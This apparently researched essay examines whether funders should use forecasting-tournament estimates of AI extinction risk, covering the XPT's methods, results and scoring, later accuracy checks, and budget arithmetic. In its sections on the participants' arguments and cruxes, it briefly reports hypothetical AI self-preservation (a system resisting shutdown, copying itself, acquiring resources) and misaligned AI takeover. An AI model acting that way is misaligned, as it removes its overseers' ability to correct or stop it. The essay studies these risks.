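# Should philanthropy rely on forecasting-tournament estimates when prioritizing AI risk?

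## How the 2022 tournament produced its estimates of AI risk

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for future events and earn scores for accuracy. Most tournaments deal with politics and economics and look a year or two ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) on a much harder subject. Participants estimated the chance that artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war, pandemics or other causes will kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of accurate forecasts, gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave it 3%.

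Philanthropic funders have to divide money between AI and other possible catastrophes, and they, their staff and their critics disagree over whether estimates like these should decide the split. In a simple expected-value calculation, which multiplies the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, moving from 0.38% to 3% makes extinction from AI nearly eight times as important, with everything else fixed. When the researcher Matt Clancy studied whether the returns to science are good, his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used, according to *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast with FRI's research director Ezra Karger (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

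### From geopolitics to extinction

The term "superforecaster" comes from Tetlock's earlier research. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers, won. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions generally concerned geopolitical events more than a month but less than a year away, and the organizers picked ones for which a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%. Superforecasters are the people who did best at this kind of forecasting. They have a real record of success, but on short-term questions with middling probabilities, whereas the 2022 question about extinction by 2100 covered the next 78 years and its answer might well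 be below 1%.

In the summer of 2021, Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant to run the XPT. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had recently published his personal estimates of the main risks to humanity in *The Precipice*, and other writers relied heavily on them because they had nothing better. COVID-19 had also made catastrophe seem less abstract. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he and Tetlock could find no systematic attempt to ask a large group about all of these risks at once, using the same definitions.

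FRI spent about six months on those definitions. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years from a given cause. "Extinction" meant the human population falling below 5,000. These definitions were a considerable improvement on earlier writing, which had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to human extinction.

### Recruitment, teams and prizes

FRI looked for experts in university laboratories, industry and think tanks, and asked its professional contacts to pass the invitation on. The recruitment notice, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described a contest in both accuracy and persuasiveness, with specialists and superforecasters on the same teams. About 500 people applied. Analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and accepted more AI experts than, say, climate experts because more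 of the questions were about AI.

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. FRI's overview of the AI results, written with Rose Hadshar, reverses those two figures, but its table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80. Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI. The 3% figure is the median answer of 29 people.

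The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged these into mixed teams, which debated and revised again.
4. Each team read the forecasts and arguments of other teams and made final changes.

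Every participant had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost. Participants wrote rationales at every stage, totaling more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments had helped most, and FRI paid cash prizes to the winners. Forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

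### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

For questions with answers by 2030, FRI used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters score best, on average, by reporting the probability they believe. The usual example is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. FRI put money in escrow to pay the most accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030.

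Scoring forecasts by squared error is close to useless for extinction. If extinction happens, no one will be alive to be paid. If it doesn't, the payment would come in 2100, and a forecaster who said 1% would take a penalty of 0.0001, while one who said 0.1% would take a penalty of 0.000001. That difference is too small to motivate anyone or to reveal who was right.

Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, described a trade-off between rigor and relevance in forecasting. Questions that resolve quickly can be scored rigorously but may have little to do with the long-run danger, while the questions that matter most take decades to resolve, by which time it may be too late to act. Ordinary tournaments also give forecasters no reason to find good early-warning signs or write explanations that policymakers could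 use. They proposed keeping accuracy scores where possible and adding "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say.

In the XPT, each participant gave three numbers for a long-run question: their own belief and their predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say. Suppose Ana believes AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and predicts medians of 0.5% for superforecasters and 4% for experts. Ben believes 0.1%, and predicts 0.3% and 1%. The actual medians turn out to be 0.38% and 3%. Ana misses by 0.12 and 1 percentage points, and Ben by 0.08 and 2. If the organizers ignore personal beliefs and add the squares of these misses, Ana wins with a penalty of about 1.01 to Ben's 4.01.

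Karger and colleagues give a game-theoretic argument that rewarding forecasters for predicting another team's median should draw out the truth. If elite forecasters on separate teams all expect one another to study the question and report their best guess, then each forecaster's best prediction of the other team's median is their own best guess at the truth. Other equilibria exist, such as everyone colluding or writing down a lazy round number, and the ground rules have to make those unattractive. The researchers found some experimental support when they split 1,500 members of the public into three groups to answer short-run questions. One group had no incentive, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one.

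The argument weakens when forecasters do not respect each other's judgment. If Ana thinks superforecasters badly underestimate AI risk, she still earns the most by predicting their low number. In *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a superforecaster who took part worried that the rule encouraged groupthink and discouraged people from using evidence that is hard to put into words. However, he thought the incentives were weak enough that forecasters' desire to be accurate might have prevailed.

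Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivized, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI's report mainly presents participants' own beliefs, for which nobody was paid. By Karger's account, 0.38% and 3% are careful, well-discussed opinions rather than incentivized forecasts.

### The estimates and the arguments behind them

The medians for AI were as follows.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
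|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humans die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (population below 5,000) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The relative gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction shrinks at longer horizons, from a factor of 200 for 2030 to about 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100, though the gap in percentage points grows. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI causes a catastrophe at all. The experts' median for catastrophe by 2100 is between five and six times the superforecasters'. The further step from catastrophe to extinction adds comparatively little to the disagreement, since the extinction median is about a quarter of the catastrophe median for experts and a little under a fifth for superforecasters.

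Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, and put the nuclear risk at 4%. They considered AI the more likely cause of extinction, giving nuclear extinction only a 0.074% chance. Experts and superforecasters gave almost identical estimates, around 0.004%, for extinction from asteroids and other causes outside human control. Karger takes this as a sign that experts do not inflate every small probability, since they agree with superforecasters where a historical base rate exists.

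Teams' written rationales focused mainly on whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a practical way to kill everyone. Skeptics doubted that larger models would keep improving without new breakthroughs, and pointed to a long record of failed predictions about AI. They thought killing everyone would be very difficult because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and humans would fight back, perhaps with AI systems of their own. They also expected regulators to act and operators to keep AI away from critical systems.

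Participants who were more worried about AI pointed out that recent progress had been faster than predicted. They listed ways AI could cause harm, including engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and noted that an AI system might need to succeed only once. They argued that even a system without malice might act to prevent its own shutdown or use up resources that people need to live. They also thought people would not keep AI out of critical systems, because the efficiency gains would be too tempting.

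Different expectations about how capable AI would become explain surprisingly little of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters expected one by 2060. They disagreed much more about its consequences. Experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The participant who wrote about the tournament recalled that many superforecasters saw recent progress as more hype, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

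### Who took part, and how hard they tried

Critics soon scrutinized the tournament's sample in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One quoted the report's finding that about 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long taken existential risk seriously. Another commenter pointed to dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suggested that the experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange conclusions.

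Karger accepts much of this. He called the recruitment of experts somewhat ad hoc and described them as a convenience sample, younger and closer to effective altruism than people usually expect experts to be. But he thinks the bias could run in either direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to enter, and three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the experts were wrong and the questions not worth their time. He also notes that the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier expert surveys. That is some reassurance about the 3%, though those surveys may have drawn on similarly self-selected people.

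Dropout is a bigger problem for claims about persuasion. In the private first stage, superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5%, and AI experts put it at 6%. By the end, the figures were 0.38% and 3%, so the gap in percentage points had roughly halved. Because so many experts left during the tournament, it is hard to tell how many changed their minds. Karger puts little weight on the change and says persuasion had little net effect.

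Some participants complained about low effort. One reported spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then waiting so long for feedback that he had forgotten his own reasoning. He also found that others' notes often looked hastily written. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives a participant's view that discussion reached sharply diminishing returns within a couple of weeks and that 59 questions were too many for people to give each enough attention. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small share of the participants. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, found some of them excellent and others like two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. He responds that any study of busy experts can be accused of low effort and that this one got more work out of its participants than its predecessors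 did, but he would still ask fewer questions next time.

### How the wording can move a small probability

A side experiment produced a more troubling result. FRI recruited several hundred members of the public online and asked them for percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI, both between those of the superforecasters and the experts. FRI then asked the same people for odds instead, and showed them the true probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events, such as death by lightning. Their medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, each more than 500,000 times lower than before.

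Further work by FRI casts doubt on whether the tiny estimates respondents gave in the new format were their true ones. When the researchers removed the lowest reference probabilities from the list, several respondents picked the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only "very unlikely" and had no particular number in mind.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), commenting in a personal capacity on its announcement, expected the new question format to have a smaller effect on superforecasters and experts, because most experts already had settled views and superforecasters are fluent with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be very large. If the new format cut the superforecasters' figure by a factor of a thousand and the experts' by ten thousand, the employee would be right, but the headline numbers would still be worthless as they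 stand. As of September 2024, FRI had not tested the new format on either group, and without that test nobody can say how much of the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3% is due to the question format.

The organizers had anticipated the general problem, and the 2022 paper called for training in judging probabilities below 1%. Avital Morris explains in a post written with FRI on the tournament's lessons that people tend to treat a very small probability as zero until asked to think about it, and then to overweight it. Karger concedes that the XPT largely glossed over how best to ask for such estimates.

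### Why the best reciprocal scorers gave lower risks

Participants who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower risks. Among superforecasters in the top fifth for this skill, known as reciprocal scoring, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among experts in the top fifth, a group of only five people, it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts as a whole. If people who predict others' forecasts well also tend to predict events well, a funder should lean toward the lower numbers. Hadshar considers that link plausible and cites evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions.

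Superforecasters may have scored higher simply because they knew each other. They and the experts were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters did better only at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the version of the study published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, reports that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range AI forecasts would be. Anyone who puts the risk at 20% and assumes that others' estimates are nearly as high will do badly at reciprocal scoring, whether or not 20% is correct. Some of the link between high scores and low risk estimates would therefore appear even if nobody in the tournament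 knew anything about AI.

In the same article, Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation of why four months of paid argument changed so few minds. People who weighed the evidence impartially should have moved closer together. Karger and colleagues think the participants behaved more like people looking for confirmation of their views, and did so more freely as the risk of embarrassing feedback receded. They note that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger will arrive late, and the forecasts alone are not enough to tell which is right.

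### The 2023 follow-up

One possible reason for the stalemate was that the XPT had covered too many topics in too little depth. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks with eleven people who were worried about AI. The worried participants were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study, and by others in effective altruism. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and could summarize each other's positions well by the end.

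The two groups' views hardly moved. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, a broader category than extinction, fell from 25% to 20%. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. FRI chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so neither group's estimate represents the views of superforecasters or experts in general. Still, the result makes lack of engagement a poor explanation for the disagreement that persisted in the XPT.

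Participants also searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would have raised the skeptics' estimate from 0.1% to about 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance, so the rise they expected from it was 0.009 percentage points (1% of 0.9). The worried group would have moved mainly in the other direction, lowering its estimate if 2030 came without such a finding. For the median pair of opponents, one of the top cruxes would close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes.

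These are participants' own guesses about how they would react, taken one question at a time. Several surprises together might change their views much more, and Karger knows of no good data on whether people can forecast changes in their own beliefs.

The two sides' forecasts were much closer over a longer horizon. Both expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the worried group. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance to a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. They disagreed mostly about timing. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. These dates reflected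 different starting assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of humans had driven many less intelligent species extinct.

### What FRI makes of the numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) does not present 0.38% as the answer. Hadshar says it is "unclear" what the forecasts tell us about AI risk, because their interpretation depends on when one expects advanced AI and which group one trusts, and because there is little evidence on how accurate forecasts are over such a long period. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate overall on questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which does not settle which group to trust. Hadshar also thinks a probability alone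 does not determine what to do. A large risk may be impossible to reduce, and a small one may deserve more money if it receives little funding. Both groups still ranked AI first for additional funds.

Karger advises against averaging the two medians and treating the result as the truth, since both groups could be wrong in the same direction. He suggests that decision-makers run any calculation with each median, 0.3% and 3%, and admit they are uncertain if the conclusions differ. A conclusion that holds at both figures does not depend on which group one trusts.

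## How accurate the forecasters have been, and which forecasters disagree

A funder choosing between 0.38% and 3% might first ask which group has been right so far. By mid-2025, the answers were known for 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The scores, which FRI published in September 2025, show that superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress and that experts underestimated it somewhat less. The scores provide very little evidence about extinction.

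### The first 38 answers

The table shows the probability that each group gave in 2022 to what later happened on four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
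| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress, but this assumes that the outcomes are independent. They all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so the evidence is much weaker than 65 to 1, and perhaps little stronger than the evidence from a single question.

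The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts also expected more progress in AI than the superforecasters did, and there they were more accurate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about technology in their own field.

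Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the very simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians did not beat extending the current trend.

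FRI also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed, but for now a funder cannot identify the right extinction estimate by looking at the answers of the XPT's best short-run forecasters.

### AI forecasts since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now collects AI forecasts through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that began surveying its members in 2025. According to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people in the AI industry, as well as 60 superforecasters. Members of the public answer the same questions.

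Many of the panel's early forecasts have already proved too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared these forecasts, including his own as a panelist, with what happened. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panelists predicted a lower score, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July.

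The largest miss was in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. Even that summer, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of a solution within the year at only 5%, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). Alexander, a blogger who often writes about forecasting, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because forecasts made with methods that work well elsewhere keep underestimating the speed of AI progress, though he notes that some experts see no special problem.

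Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. His comparison is informal, and he chose the questions. Many of them depend on the same acceleration, so a forecaster who missed it would get many of them wrong. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This matters for the dispute over extinction because the superforecasters in the XPT doubted the consequences of advanced AI even more than its arrival.

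Some forecasters did much better at short range. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in an online survey about AI progress in 2025 was basically right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two others, and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, a test of hacking skills. The respondents tended to be worried about AI risk. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that they underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. They were forecasting only a year ahead, which is easier than forecasting over the nearly three years between the XPT and the 2025 olympiad. Their success is a reason to consult people who follow AI closely about next year's models, but it is much weaker evidence that their views on extinction are accurate.

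The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use LEAP to identify which panelists forecast AI most accurately, according to its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A funder could then check whether those panelists have unusual views about risk.

Superforecasters now expect AI to be more important by 2040 than they did in LEAP's first survey. LEAP repeated the question in spring 2026, using a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that among people who answered both times, superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Both groups now give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, meaning AI that outperforms a strong professional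 at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much. If the panel does agree by then, the median superforecaster expects it to happen in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

The same survey shows how quickly even revised forecasts can become outdated. The median superforecaster expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.5 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

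### What faster progress does to the risk estimates

After the XPT, FRI asked participants how likely extinction would be if AGI or extremely fast economic growth arrived by 2070. Hadshar compares the answers with the same respondents' original forecasts. The medians of those forecasts differ slightly from the tournament's headline medians because not everyone answered the follow-up.

| Extinction risk | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
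|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no condition | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, if world output grows more than 15% in one year by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

By their own account, then, superforecasters who come to expect AGI sooner should also raise their estimate of extinction risk. In that survey they gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. If the risk is 1% with AGI and 0.225% overall, the risk without AGI must be about 0.11%, because 0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × 0.11% ≈ 0.225%. Forecasts from LEAP's superforecasters now imply at least a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 (half of 80%). Putting 40% into the same formula gives an extinction risk of about 0.47%, roughly double the original figure. If AGI by 2070 were certain, the risk would be 1%.

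This calculation is rough because medians do not combine exactly in this way, and LEAP has different panelists and a less demanding definition of AGI. A more serious problem is that the follow-up question was about human extinction but did not say that AI had to be the cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was also 1%, so someone could have answered 1% without thinking that AGI adds any danger.

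Conditional forecasts are also hard to interpret, as Alexander illustrates with elections. A forecaster might expect a bad economy if the opposition wins because bad economies help the opposition win. Similarly, a world that gets AGI early may also have weak regulation or an arms race between countries. The 1% and 6% figures include the effects of whatever else forecasters associate with early AGI, so they do not measure how much danger AGI itself would cause.

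Even if AGI were certain to arrive by 2070, the experts' figure would be six times the superforecasters'. The benchmark results cannot resolve that remaining disagreement, because they test beliefs about how soon AI will become capable, not about how likely capable AI is to kill everyone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, the skeptics already expected AI to surpass humans at almost all economically relevant work by 2100, and still put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%. Such skeptics can be wrong about every benchmark date and need to change only when they expect capable AI to arrive. An earlier arrival may still matter, since it leaves less time to make AI safe.

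Experts' estimates of AI risk depend heavily on how fast they assume AI will progress. In LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, the median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, as the XPT defined it, at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The larger LEAP panel's estimate for slow progress is about the same as the 2.13% given by superforecasters in the XPT, and its estimate for rapid progress is close to the 12% given by the XPT's AI experts.

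It is less clear how likely the panel considers the fast world. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events, not how likely they thought rapid progress was. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* at first reported from the answers that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. FRI corrected the report after readers objected.

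The median superforecaster sees a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert. Superforecasters disagree with worried experts mainly about whether such harm could grow large enough to threaten human survival.

### Why waiting will not settle it soon

Almost all the evidence that people can forecast well comes from short horizons. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined about a million resolved questions from four platforms and found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened, although they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The forecast horizons ranged from hours to years, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

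There is a little evidence on longer periods. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would change their nuclear weapons status, but not at predicting which borders would move. Expertise can evidently improve forecasts decades ahead on some subjects, but nobody knows whether AI risk is one of them.

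Waiting will provide little useful evidence about whether superforecasters or AI experts are right. Superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance that AI would cause no catastrophe by 2030, and AI experts gave 99.65%. If 2030 passes without one, the odds favoring the superforecasters over the experts should rise by a factor of 99.99/99.65, or about 1.003. Reaching 2050 without a catastrophe would raise those odds by a factor of only about 1.04, since experts put the risk by then at 5%. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the experts, but it would come too late to help grantmakers much.

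The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would be strong evidence for the experts' timelines, but it wouldn't show what AGI is likely to do. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes the 2030 results will at least show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have distinctive views on existential risk.

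### Skilled forecasters with higher estimates

The superforecasters also disagreed a good deal with one another, which their median doesn't show. In the first stage of the XPT, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2030 was about one in a million, but one superforecaster gave 21.9% and at least one gave zero.

Samotsvety, a small team with a strong record in forecasting competitions, published much higher estimates in 2022. Thirteen of its forecasters estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would take over by 2100. The XPT superforecasters had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%.

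Samotsvety and the XPT superforecasters answered different questions. Samotsvety's forecasters assumed that no other catastrophe would come before AI systems capable of advanced planning. An AI could also take over without killing a tenth of humanity, and people could use obedient AI to kill that many without any takeover. These differences make the two figures hard to compare, but they probably do not explain a gap this large. The XPT had many more superforecasters and rewarded them for predicting one another's answers. Samotsvety's members may have spent longer on the subject and known more about the technology, though this is partly guesswork. Forecasters with good general records do not all give low estimates of AI risk.

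Belonging to Samotsvety does not commit a forecaster to a high estimate of AI risk. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster there, wrote in 2023 that very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, made him uneasy. He worried that people find and spread arguments for the danger more readily than arguments against it, and that long chains of reasoning built on imprecise concepts deserve more doubt than they usually get. Recent surprises in AI do not really answer these concerns, because extending a trend in benchmark scores would have anticipated much of the progress, while the case for extinction needs many more steps.

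### Whether to defer to superforecasters

The simplest argument for deferring to superforecasters, their track record, gives a funder little reason to prefer them to experts on AI. They have proved their skill in public, unlike most people with strong opinions about AI, but mostly in geopolitics. On the XPT's resolved questions they did no better than the experts overall, and on AI they did clearly worse. Their record is still some reason to trust them over a confident amateur, since both superforecasters and experts beat the public by a wide margin.

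Alexander, who was already worried about AI, took the tournament as a serious challenge to his views. In a 2023 essay, he asked whether anyone may look at such a result and still disagree. He doubted the result partly because many participants had probably not met the arguments about extinction before, and a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was probably too little to absorb them. The 2023 adversarial collaboration is evidence against this explanation, because its skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on AI alone and barely changed their views.

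He also complained that the skeptics' arguments, when he finally heard them, were the same weak ones he had dismissed elsewhere. Peter McCluskey, the XPT participant whose teammates had dismissed recent AI progress as hype, had a similar experience. By contrast, another participant complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

The scored results support McCluskey on one point. Skeptics in the XPT had argued that larger models might stop improving without new breakthroughs, but progress has been much faster than they expected. Their belief that operators would keep AI out of critical systems also looks doubtful. When LEAP asked how a major AI-driven harm event might happen, errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure were among the most common answers. Other skeptical arguments are unaffected, because nothing that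 has happened since 2022 shows that an AI could find and kill people in remote places or would have any reason to try.

Critics of the experts argue that people who choose to work on existential risk already believe in it and may depend on it for a living. The LEAP results lend this some support. LEAP's broader group of experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% even when told to assume rapid progress, slightly below the 12% that XPT experts gave without that assumption. But 10% is almost five times the superforecasters' 2022 estimate, so self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference between experts and superforecasters.

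Alexander also suggested a compromise in which people act on the consensus forecast but keep reporting their private estimates. If everyone instead moves their stated view toward the consensus, later surveys will count the same opinion many times, which will look like independent agreement. A funder would therefore ask advisers what they believed before they saw the XPT numbers.

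## How a probability of catastrophe becomes a share of the budget

A funder who has settled on a probability of extinction from AI, whether 0.38%, 3% or something in between, still doesn't know how much to spend on preventing it. The standard calculation has two more terms:

value of the next dollar = probability of the disaster × loss if it happens × fraction of the risk that the dollar removes

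A forecasting tournament estimates only the first term, the probability of catastrophe. The loss depends on how many people would die and on whether the funder also counts people who would otherwise be born later. The fraction of the risk removed depends on what researchers, campaigners and governments could do with more money. That fraction usually shrinks as a field receives more money, because the best projects tend to get funded first.

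XPT participants forecast what they thought would happen, so their probabilities already account for any laws and safety work they expected. Bridget Williams, writing with FRI about biological risks, calls this a limitation and suggests asking for forecasts under different policies. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction from one would be close to zero, but giving up on deflection because of that figure would raise it. Some superforecasters thought AI risk was low partly because they expected regulators to act. A funder who stopped supporting AI policy work because of their estimate could help make the risk higher than they forecast.

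### AI against nuclear war and pandemics

A funder choosing among catastrophic risks needs only the ratios between their probabilities, because the ranking would stay the same if every estimate were ten times too high. Superforecasters rated extinction by 2100 about 5 times as likely from AI as from nuclear war (0.38% against 0.074%), and experts rated it about 5.5 times as likely (3% against 0.55%). The experts' nuclear figure, from an FRI post on nuclear risk, is the median estimate of 13 nuclear specialists, so the two expert figures come from different people. On either group's figures, the next dollar reduces extinction risk more if spent on nuclear work only if it would remove at least five times as large a fraction of nuclear risk as it would of AI risk.

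The groups disagree much less about this ratio than about the probabilities themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pathogens, which is likely one reason for this.

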